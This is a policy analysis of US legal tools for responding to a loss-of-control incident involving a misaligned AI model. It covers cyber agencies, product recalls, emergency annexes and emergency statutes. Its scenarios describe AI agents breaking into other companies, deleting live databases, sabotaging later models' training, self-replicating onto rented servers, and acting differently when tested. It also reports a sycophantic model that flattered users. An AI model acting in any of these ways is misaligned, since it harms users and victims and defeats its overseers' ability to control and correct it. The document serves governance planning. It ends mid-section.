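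The FBI and CISA have dealt with compromised suppliers before, including SolarWinds, which hackers broke into and used to reach its customers. But SolarWinds, its customers and the government were all on the same side against the hackers. In a loss-of-control incident, the developer may disagree with the government about whether the model is dangerous, and may want to keep it running for research or for paying users.

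By six that evening, the agencies want every copy of the model stopped. The developer stops the test but keeps using a related version internally that it considers safe. CISA can only ask it to reconsider. The FBI can seek a warrant for the logs, which would show what the related version has been doing, but the warrant would not require the developer to stop using the model. The administration has pressed a developer in other ways at least once. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not give the legal basis.

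On Wednesday the agencies turn to other possible victims. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally defer to the affected company about notifying other companies and the public. That is reasonable when the company has been robbed, but it is a poor rule when the company is a developer that can limit bad publicity by delaying notification. Because the rule applies only "generally", officials can depart from it, and they should decide quickly which kind of company they are dealing with.

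The developer decides for itself whether to resume testing. Even within the government, the annex leaves the decision to restart a system to the agency that owns it, and the lead agencies only make a recommendation. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for senior executives to be more involved in such decisions. That might have helped OpenAI when it resumed its evaluations on July 7, but the company would still have made the decision itself.

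### What changes in the other cases

The FBI would have much less to do if an agent destroyed data using access it was given, as in Case B, because there may be no crime to investigate. CISA could still help the customer on request. If civilian federal agencies were using the same agent, CISA could order them to disconnect it, which is probably the quickest compulsory step the cyber agencies could take in any of the four cases. Private customers would get a warning at most. An unwanted payment that endangered no data might not count as a cyber incident even under PPD-41.

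In Case C, the cyber agencies would depend on a call from the developer or from an employee acting on their own. CAISI might hear of the problem if it was testing the model under a voluntary agreement. CISA would need an invitation to help, and the FBI would need evidence of a crime, which it probably wouldn't find.

The FBI's remote warrants are most useful in Case D. If the copies had hijacked computers across the United States, the bureau could treat them much like a botnet and try to delete them, although it would have to connect them to a crime first. Copies on servers that somebody had paid for would be harder to reach that way, and the quickest way to stop them would be to persuade the cloud companies to cut them off. The FBI would need help from foreign governments to reach servers abroad, and even one copy left running could spread again.

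## Whether a misaligned model can be recalled as a product

The cyber agencies can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but they have no clear power to order it. Product regulators can order recalls of cars, toys and medical devices, even when nobody has committed a crime. That power is relevant because a misaligned model is arguably a faulty product with no attacker behind it. Recall could work for some products that contain a model, but it fits the model itself poorly.

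### What a recall needs

In a recall, a manufacturer warns the people who have a dangerous product and then repairs it, replaces it or refunds the price. This works only if someone has put the product on the market, the manufacturer or regulator can state what is wrong with it, someone can find the units, and a remedy exists. A crib with a loose rail meets all four conditions because the maker sold it, can describe the fault, can trace most of the cribs through shops, and can send each family a new bracket.

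### The three nearest regulators

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use, so a free product can qualify. The definition excludes products that consumers do not customarily buy or use, which probably rules out a coding agent sold only to businesses.

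It is unclear whether the word "article" covers standalone software. Congress chose it in 1972 with physical goods in mind, and it is an awkward fit for a chatbot used through a web browser. A lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't require a product to be solid. In CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), the agency's staff found no statute authorising it to regulate AI applications specifically, but considered consumer products with built-in AI to be within its authority. The commissioners had not reviewed or accepted the report, so it does not settle the question.

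The CPSC would also have to show a danger to people's health. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that wants clearer limits on the agency, quotes the recall test, under which a "product defect" must create "a substantial risk of injury to the public". The statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so losing a hard drive full of files does not count. If the agency meets the test, it can require a company to notify the public and repair or replace the product, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). It must first offer the company a hearing, and a contested case can take years.

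The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has much clearer authority over software. In guidance on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) wrote that it considers software, including updates supplied after a sale, to be motor vehicle equipment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, it can order a manufacturer, after hearing its arguments, to remedy a safety defect and send owners a notice that includes "a clear description of the defect". This power would cover a general-purpose model that a carmaker built into a car, but not the same model when used to write software in an office.

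The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has the quickest of the three powers. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a company to immediately stop distributing a device that would probably cause death or serious harm to health. The company gets a hearing afterwards, and the FDA can then extend the order to a recall. An official facing a loss of control would want a similar power, but the FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot does not normally become a medical device just because many people ask it about their symptoms.

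### How NHTSA got Tesla to change Autopilot

Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall is a good example of a software recall because Tesla disagreed with the regulator, NHTSA. The dispute concerned Autosteer, which helps with steering while the driver remains responsible for the car. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), NHTSA opened an investigation on August 13, 2021, into eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. It moved to a deeper engineering analysis in June 2022 and demanded extensive information from Tesla at both stages.

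In October 2023 NHTSA began presenting its tentative conclusions to Tesla. It was concerned that Autosteer did too little to stop drivers from misusing it by not paying attention. Tesla did not accept the analysis, but on December 5 it agreed to a voluntary recall of 2,031,220 vehicles. A week later it began updating the software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

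By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars had received the fix, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is 98.8 percent, an excellent result for a recall, but nearly 24,000 cars still lacked the fix after two years. Installing the software also didn't prove that it worked, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the changes were adequate.

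NHTSA had leverage because Tesla knew the agency could issue an order, though it never had to. The process still took 28 months from the first investigation to the first update. Much of the argument was about whether to blame the car or its driver, and a developer would have the same argument with a customer who had given an agent too much access.

### Rolling back a model on the developer's servers

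If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can replace it even faster than Tesla updated its cars. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything, and OpenAI mentions no regulator taking part.

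Finding the units and delivering a remedy can therefore be easy for a hosted model, but a rollback only helps if the older version is safe. One update had made the sycophancy much worse, so there was a better version to go back to. If a model acquired a bad goal early in its training, earlier versions may share it. A developer also has to know where all its versions are running, and in July 2026 OpenAI missed one for several days. A rollback also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as creating accounts on someone else's servers.

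### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If they later find a serious fault, they can take down the download page and offer a corrected version, but they can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Commenting on the GPT-4o episode, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute called this a problem with open-source models. Model weights have no equivalent of the state registration records that car manufacturers can use to find owners. People also modify the weights and republish them under new names, so even a careful user may not know that a warning applies.

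A recall notice could still do some good. Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July, and a company like that would probably heed a warning about a model it used. Large hosting services might also remove the files. Recalls of physical goods also miss some units, and regulators accept this because a crib left in use endangers only the family that owns it. A surviving copy of a model that can spread by itself could endanger many other people, so reaching 98.8 percent of the copies might not be enough.

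### Models that were never sold

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 950 vehicles that it had never offered for sale (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). Cruise or General Motors owned all of the vehicles, so there were no outside owners to notify. The recall weakens an argument that an AI developer might make, that a model used only inside the company cannot be recalled because it was never sold.

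The recall followed a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but struck her too. The Cruise software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the vehicle began pulling over, dragging her forward. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day under a standing order for automated vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16 and later closed it, citing the recall (*NHTSA's PE23018 Close Resume*). Cruise filed the recall on November 7, five weeks after the crash.

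The cars came off the road because California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later, not because of the recall. No American regulator licenses frontier models, so none could suspend a developer's permit. The precedent is also limited because Cruise was using its cars on public streets, where NHTSA's authority does not depend on a sale. OpenAI's research prototype was running in a test environment on the company's own network, and none of the three regulators has general authority over software there.

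### Whether misalignment is a defect

Cruise could trace its problem to its collision detection software. Engineers may not be able to trace misalignment to a specific component, because a model's behaviour comes from an enormous number of weights that nobody wrote by hand. OpenAI had trouble explaining even why its GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem.

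Road-safety law answers much of this objection. Citing court decisions from the 1970s, NHTSA maintains that it can find a defect without an engineering explanation. It can rely on the product's record if there have been "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The number only has to be more than trivial, and the agency also considers how severe the harm is and how often comparable products fail. A defect that makes a driver lose control of a vehicle can count as a safety defect no matter how few injuries are likely. Cruise recalled its software even though it expected a similar crash with a risk of serious injury only once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fortune (2023).

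By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps deleting live databases is defective whether or not anyone can explain why. The regulator would still need a specific description of the defect, such as "deletes live data when a test fails", so that customers know what to watch for and engineers know what to fix. "Pursues goals its developer did not intend" would be too broad, because it probably applies to every current model to some degree.

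Confirming that the defect is gone is harder. After extensive simulations, Cruise could state that a car with the new software would have stayed still on October 2. An AI developer can also replay the situation in which its model misbehaved, but good behaviour in the replay is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. A regulator might therefore be able to prove that a model was defective but not confirm that the developer had repaired it.

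### Acting on the product that contains the model

The best argument for using existing recall powers is that regulators can act on the toy, car or medical device that contains the model, without recalling the model itself. The manufacturer often knows who bought the product and can switch off the AI feature or replace the model. The regulator already understands what the product is for and what injuries it could cause.

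AI toys are an obvious candidate for a recall. A November 2025 report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, described toys with chatbots that would hold sexually explicit conversations with children (Retail Consumer Products Law blog, 2026). Senators urged the CPSC to act, but the agency had issued no formal guidance on such toys. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) offers a public health framework for AI companion bots. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has called more generally for enforcing existing laws against dangerous AI products (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

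This approach is sound for products that can physically hurt people. It is less useful for agents that write code or manage accounts, which caused most of the known incidents in 2026. Those agents have no obvious safety regulator, and the harm they cause is usually lost data or money. If one model is built into thousands of products, each agency would also see only the failures in its own field and might not realise they had a common cause.

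### Bills that would treat AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could bring cases within four years, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Lanphear (2025), a product-liability lawyer, writes that the bill would overturn the rule in most American courts that electronic data is not a product under strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

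The bill would establish that AI is a product in these lawsuits, but it would not make AI a "consumer product" under the CPSC's separate statute. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed making developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack someone (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Both bills would give developers a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but a court case would usually come far too late to stop one.

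A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs, would let each agency make rules for automated decision systems that are likely to contribute materially to violations of the laws it enforces. Its findings refer to "uncertainty regarding the scope and application of existing authorities". The bill could help an agency that already has jurisdiction over a product, but it would not make data loss an injury under the CPSC's statute, and writing rules takes months at best.

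None of these proposals appears to have become law. A selective tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated on August 3, listed only one enacted AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. A separate House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The European Union can already order a general-purpose model off its market.

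### Recall in the four cases

In Case A, a recall would probably not affect the system doing the damage. Withdrawing the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July would not have stopped OpenAI's internal test. A break-in at another company is also not the kind of injury that the CPSC, NHTSA or the FDA regulates.

Case B comes closest to an ordinary recall. The agent is on the market, its customers can describe what it does wrong, and the developer can usually replace it on its own servers. But no regulator has the authority to require a recall unless the agent is part of something like a car or a medical device. If the agent deletes a company's database, the developer decides whether to roll the agent back to an earlier version.

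There is no product to recall in Case C, because the model has not left the developer. If it has poisoned the training of a later model that goes on sale, a regulator might be able to act on a product containing that later model, but only after someone discovers the sabotage.

As with released weights, the developer in Case D has no list of the machines running the model and no way to install a fix on them. The copies may also be hidden. The useful part of a recall would be the public notice, which could describe what cloud companies should look for on their servers.

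## How the National Response Framework chooses a lead agency

Unlike cyber law and product recall, disaster planning does not require a hacker, a crime or a product on sale. The National Response Framework, the federal government's general plan for emergencies, can apply to almost any incident that needs help from several agencies. For a few hazards, such as a radiation leak, planners have also decided in advance which agency leads, but they have published no such plan for AI. The president would have to choose a lead agency, or the agencies would have to agree on one, during the loss-of-control incident.

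### The directive behind the framework

The framework goes back to an order issued after the September 11 attacks. Bush (2003), in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, made the Secretary of Homeland Security the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The Secretary must coordinate federal resources after a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of these conditions holds:

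- Another federal agency, acting under its own authority, has asked the Secretary for help.
- State and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal help.
- More than one federal agency has become substantially involved.
- The president has told the Secretary to take charge.

A large AI incident would almost certainly meet the third condition, since the FBI, CISA and CAISI would all have reasons to get involved. But the incident would first have to be an emergency, a word that HSPD-5 doesn't define. A blackout caused by an AI agent would clearly qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the company contained it with its own staff and contractors.

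HSPD-5 does not change other agencies' legal powers. The Attorney General still leads criminal investigations of terrorism, the Secretary of State coordinates with other countries, and the Secretary of Defense keeps command of the armed forces. The Secretary of Homeland Security can therefore be responsible for a response but unable to give orders to most of the people in it. The directive also gives the Secretary no power over private companies.

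HSPD-5 also called for a single national plan, which became the National Response Framework in 2008. Under its "all-hazards" approach, planners prepare for effects that many emergencies share, such as injuries and power cuts, instead of writing a complete plan for each cause. Most of the practical work falls to 15 emergency support functions, none of which is for AI. Each function groups the agencies that do one kind of job. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads on hazardous materials, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates information and planning.

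### Naming a lead agency

FEMA coordinates the federal response when the president declares a disaster or emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief statute. Most incidents that need a national response never get such a declaration. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a second procedure for these incidents, set out in President Obama's 2016 directive PPD-44. The president may designate a lead federal agency, or the agencies involved may agree to recognise one. The lead agency then appoints a senior official to set priorities, find gaps in the response, work with states and companies, and speak to the public.

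FEMA can lend the lead agency staff with experience running large responses, but the lead agency normally has to pay for them. That could be a problem for a small office like CAISSI. FEMA may also limit its help if it needs the same people for a hurricane.

Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief, explained in Domestic Preparedness that PPD-44 draws on experience showing that having one lead agency helps, but defaulting to the Secretary of Homeland Security works badly. The lead should instead be the agency with the most statutory authority over that type of incident. This rule works well for an oil spill, but it does not clearly identify a lead for an incident involving a misaligned model. The FBI has the strongest powers to collect evidence, CISA has the clearest duty to help victims, and CAISI knows the most about the models, but none of them has general authority over a frontier developer.

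According to Roller, the White House at first gave PPD-44 to only a small group of agencies, so many of the officials who were supposed to follow it couldn't read it.

### How the nuclear annex assigns the lead

Incident annexes supplement the general plans. According to FEMA, they cover roles, tasks and resources for "a unique threat or hazard" that the general plans do not address. The nuclear annex is a useful model for AI because it deals with a dangerous technology that usually has an identifiable owner. Congress required the president by statute to publish a plan for accidents at nuclear power facilities (Federal Register, 1996). It does not appear to have required anything similar for AI.

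Under FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the lead normally goes to the agency that owns, authorises or regulates the facility or activity that caused the incident. These are the main assignments:

| Source of the incident | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| A facility, weapon or material belonging to the Defense Department or the Energy Department | The department concerned |
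| A facility or material licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or by a state under an agreement with it | NRC |
| A facility that nobody licenses, or whose owner cannot pay or respond | EPA |
| Lost or abandoned material, if the incident is accidental | Energy Department |
| Material on a NASA spacecraft that falls on the United States | NASA |
| Unlicensed material in the coastal zone | Coast Guard |
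| Any deliberate incident | Homeland Security, through FEMA |

Agencies' duties for the same radioactive material change with who owns it and what people have done to it. If a truck carrying a licensed radioactive source crashes and the source leaks, the NRC leads the response. If the source falls off the truck and turns up months later in a scrapyard, the lead would probably pass to the Energy Department. If a thief takes the source and builds a dirty bomb, FEMA leads the response while the FBI investigates.

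The annex also covers the period before anyone knows the cause. By policy, officials treat any possible terrorist incident as actual terrorism until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. This lets them protect evidence and look for further attacks before they know whether there was an attacker.

More than one agency can lead at once. If an accident at a licensed plant has effects outside the site, FEMA may coordinate the wider federal response while the NRC keeps primary authority on site. An agency that receives a request for help in another agency's area must notify the correct lead agency. A facility's owner is responsible for managing the consequences inside it, and NRC licensees must by law notify the NRC and the state and local authorities.

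FEMA uses "command" to mean giving orders under explicit legal authority, and "coordinate" to mean exchanging information so that officials can do their jobs. FEMA also states that the annex creates no new authorities. The NRC can order a plant to shut down because Congress gave it that power in separate statutes, and the annex only makes sure the other agencies know who has it.

### How the biological annex differs

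Under the biological annex, the lead agency depends mostly on who or what is sick, because an outbreak usually has no owner or licence to go by. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads when a disease threatens people, and the Department of Agriculture leads when it threatens livestock or crops. The FBI investigates if someone may have released the disease on purpose, but doctors don't have to wait for its findings, since patients need much the same treatment either way.

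An AI incident could resemble either kind. When a model is running on its developer's servers, officials know whose it is, and the nuclear approach makes sense. When agents of unknown origin turn up in several companies' networks, the incident looks more like an outbreak, and the agency that can best help the victims would have to lead at first.

### No published annex for AI

A December 2018 copy of the *National Preparedness Resource Library* lists seven incident annexes, which cover biological incidents, catastrophes, cyber incidents, food and agriculture, mass evacuation, nuclear and radiological incidents, and terrorism. The government has also published an annex on long power outages, and the 2023 nuclear annex refers to another on oil and chemical incidents. None of these annexes is about AI. FEMA keeps some plans off its public website for security reasons, so an unpublished AI plan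 is possible, but no agency has mentioned one.

The Future Society writes more broadly that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system "crosses a dangerous capability threshold". In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that AI was also missing from the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for major threats. They recommended formal plans for specific AI scenarios, with regular drills and triggers agreed in advance.

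The cyber annex is the closest match among the existing annexes. Officials would now use PPD-41 for the same purpose, and it suits Case A better than the other cases.

### Changes since 2025

This planning system may change. In March 2025, *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) ordered a review of the main preparedness policies, including HSPD-5 and PPD-44, within 240 days. The review was to "move away from an all-hazards approach" and towards planning based on particular risks, with state and local governments taking on more of the work. The order also described the emergency support functions and similar lists as overlapping and too broad, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

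Both deadlines have passed. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described HSPD-5, PPD-44 and the 2019 edition of the framework as the current guidance, so the review had apparently not replaced them. A shift towards particular risks could allow for an AI annex. But giving the states more work would help little with a runaway model, since a governor has no better access to the developer than federal officials do.

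FEMA has had a difficult two years. President Trump suggested dissolving it in its current form, and many experienced leaders left. According to government auditors quoted by the Congressional Research Service, FEMA entered the 2025 hurricane season with only 12 percent of its incident management workforce available for new disasters. It then went without a permanent administrator until Cameron Hamilton took over on August 10, 2026 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

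FEMA has since been rebuilding, but Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, found that states were unsure what federal support they could count on. In November, Richardson (2026), a former acting head of the agency, discussed a leaked memo on winding down routine disaster assistance within six months in *Last Chance*. He doubted the plan would succeed, and argued that FEMA's headquarters needed at most 1,000 people instead of roughly 6,000. Cuts on that scale would leave FEMA with fewer people to lend to another agency during an AI incident.

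Congress is also considering reforms to FEMA. *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026) covers a July hearing on the FEMA Act, whose supporters mainly want to make disaster aid easier to get. Some of the reform bills would make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency. Unless HSPD-5 were rewritten, the Secretary of Homeland Security would then remain responsible for managing incidents but no longer control the agency with the staff to do it.

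### When the lead is unclear or changes

If an AI incident happened today, the government would probably improvise its choice of lead agency at first. Such improvisation has gone badly before, even for hazards the government understood much better than it understands AI.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The federal plan at the time made the FBI the lead agency for the crime and FEMA the lead for its consequences. Senator Barbara Mikulski still had to ask at a hearing who was in charge of the decontamination. EPA head Christine Todd Whitman replied that the new Office of Homeland Security had overall responsibility, but that the House and Senate sergeants at arms were calling in responders on Capitol Hill. The Capitol Police Board eventually hired an outside consultant to command the response there.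 A 2002 review cited by the Congressional Research Service found that early confusion over who was in charge had slowed the work, and that most participants didn't know how useful the federal plan could be.

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, HHS was the lead agency, but its new secretary had not yet taken office, so Secretary of Homeland Security Janet Napolitano used her default role under HSPD-5 to act as the government's spokesperson. Roller writes that Napolitano and the HHS leaders had no clear chain of command between them, and that the official review noted the resulting coordination problems.

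The lead agency changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS led the federal response at first, as the biological annex provided. In mid-March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating it. The change made sense because HHS had the medical knowledge but FEMA was better at moving supplies and working with every state at once. However, HHS kept its legal powers over public health, so the agency with the most relevant authority was no longer coordinating the response. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities. It did so partly because HHS had persistently failed to establish clear roles and responsibilities.

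A president can override an annex, so it doesn't guarantee a stable lead, but it does give officials a known starting point, which they lacked in July 2026. The lead in an AI incident might well pass from one agency to another, as it did in the pandemic. CAISSI could reasonably lead while the problem was inside one company, but it has no field staff to send if AI agents start disrupting hospitals.

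### What an AI annex would have to decide

An AI annex would first need a trigger. The October guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA defines an SI control incident, but its definition includes events too small for a national response, so the government would need its own severity scale. One practical trigger would be that the developer cannot show it has stopped every copy of the system. A near-miss could require a phone call to the government without activating the whole plan.

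The annex would then have to assign a lead agency for each cause. The nuclear rules suggest some answers for the four cases, but the lack of a federal licence for frontier models complicates each one.

| | Closest nuclear rule | What it would mean for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: agents break into another company | One lead on site, another for effects outside | CAISSI works with the developer, CISA with the victim | At first nobody may know who the developer is |
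| Case B: agent misuses granted access | The regulator of the material leads | The customer's regulator leads, for example a banking agency | Many customers have no such regulator |
| Case C: sabotage or copying inside the developer | The NRC leads at a licensed plant | CAISSI leads | It can enter only if the developer agrees |
| Case D: uncontrolled copies on rented servers | The Energy Department leads on lost material | The agency best able to find and remove the copies leads, probably the FBI with CISA's help | Copies can move, and some will be abroad |

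Technical support is a separate decision, because the agency with the best experts need not lead. Under the nuclear annex, responders can draw on standing groups such as the Federal Radiological Monitoring and Assessment Center. For AI, the obvious candidates are the three offices that wrote the October guidance: CAISSI, CISA and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The developer's engineers would know the model best, but they would also be investigating their own employer. An AI annex could name outside evaluators and provide for their security clearances in advance.

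The hardest part would be handing over the lead when officials learn they were wrong about the cause. Treating an unexplained intrusion as deliberate until the FBI decides otherwise would preserve evidence, as it does in radiation incidents. But it could lead investigators to search for a human attacker when there isn't one. The annex could avoid this by requiring someone to contact the leading AI developers on the first day, whatever the FBI suspects.

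The investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996, is an encouraging precedent because two agencies could start work before anyone had settled whether the explosion was a crime or an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and worked closely with the FBI, since the explosion might have been terrorism. They found no evidence of an attack, and the board traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank.

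What the incident damages may also prompt a hand-over. The annex to PPD-41, printed in Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), provides for a combined coordination group when a cyber incident also has physical effects. An AI annex could do the same for cases where AI agents move from stealing data to interfering with a power plant.

### Whether AI needs its own annex

Most emergency work deals with consequences, which is a good reason to doubt that AI needs an annex. If an agent shuts down part of the electricity grid, utilities have to restore power and hospitals need generators, just as they would after an ice storm. The power outage annex already covers much of this. A new annex would also be one more document for officials to learn, and the anthrax responders hardly knew the general plan. Plans can also conflict. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, states were supposed to run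 the response with federal support under the general framework, but the oil spill plan put federal officials in charge. Admiral Thad Allen, who commanded the response, warned afterwards that trying to reconcile them during a disaster would probably make the response worse.

But a general plan works less well when the cause is still active and somebody may be able to stop it. An AI model, unlike an ice storm, may have someone who can switch it off, but the power outage annex doesn't assign anyone to find out who that is. Crews could restore the grid several times while the agent kept attacking it. In Case C, there may be no outside damage for a consequence-based plan to respond to, even though early action would probably do the most good there.

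A short annex could cover the AI system itself and leave its effects to the existing plans. By 1996, nuclear planners were dividing the work this way, with a lead agency coordinating the overall response and FEMA coordinating the non-radiological support. The government has also planned for faulty software with no attacker. In the late 1990s, officials feared that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. FEMA prepared a supplement to the federal response plan and checked that emergency services and the plan's support systems would keep working.

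Planners for the year-2000 computer problem knew when it would occur, and the computers' owners wanted to fix it. But the developer of a misaligned model may not agree that the model needs to stop, and could refuse to shut it down even if an annex required CAISI to call within an hour.

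## What United States emergency statutes allow against a developer

An annex could name a lead agency, but that agency would still need legal authority to order a developer to stop a model. Presidents often turn to emergency statutes when ordinary law gives them too little authority. Congress wrote these statutes for hurricanes, foreign enemies, wartime shortages and blackouts, and none of them mentions switching off an AI system. After a loss of control, the president could probably force an American developer to hand over information, but an order to stop the model would be much easier to challenge.

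### The steel mills and the limit on presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike by steelworkers and ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

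Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel seizure case than on the majority opinion. Jackson thought a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has done nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories when it wrote the labour law of 1947. A presidential order to stop a model would probably fall in the uncertain group today if no statute supported it. The president's position would be weaker if Congress voted down one of the bills that would create a shutdown power.

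Truman could have tried using the original Defense Production Act, which let the government requisition property, but his lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president who wanted to take over a data centre today could not rely on it.

### Disaster aid and declared emergencies

The Stafford Act has the widest trigger of these statutes. The U.S. Code defines an emergency as any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property and public health, or to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A runaway AI system could meet that definition before it had done any damage. A "major disaster" has to be a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. An explosion caused by an AI agent at a chemical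 plant would qualify, but a blackout or the loss of every patient record in a hospital chain would not. An emergency brings more limited aid than a major disaster, according to FEMA's *Stafford Act*.

Under the Stafford Act, the president can declare an emergency, normally at a governor's request. The president can act without a request when the federal government has primary responsibility for the problem, as President Trump did for COVID-19 in March 2020. The declaration has no fixed end date. It releases money and supplies and lets the president direct federal agencies to use their existing powers. Courts would rarely question the declaration, but it gives the government nothing to enforce against a developer. If an AI agent cut off a hospital's power, the Act would let FEMA deliver generators but not order anyone to stop the agent.

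The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares a national emergency, a term it does not define. A declaration makes more than a hundred powers in other statutes available, but the Act itself grants none. The president must name the statutes he intends to use, publish the declaration and notify Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. Courts seldom examine whether the emergency was real, but they do examine whether the statute he used allows what he did. A president who declared an AI emergency would therefore still need a statute that covers stopping a model.

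### IEEPA and the foreign interest

During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block, regulate or prohibit transactions and the use of property. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions, but it binds anyone subject to American jurisdiction. Wilful violations can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or in substantial part outside the United States. Any property the president acts against must also involve some interest of a foreign country or foreign national. IEEPA would suit an incident in which a foreign company's agents attacked American networks, but not one in which a Californian company trained a model and lost control of it in California. The company's foreign investors and customers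 might satisfy the property requirement, since courts have interpreted "any interest" generously in sanctions cases, but they would not make the source of the threat foreign.

The Supreme Court made such arguments riskier in February 2026, when it held six to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear wording before accepting that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political importance. The ruling did not remove the power to block or prohibit transactions, which a shutdown order would use. But a president who used a sanctions law to shut down a leading American company's main product would face the same demand for clear wording, and would probably lose unless the foreign connection was real.

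IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied on these exemptions to block an order against TikTok. A developer might argue that its published model weights are informational materials too, but no court appears to have decided whether they are.

### The Defense Production Act

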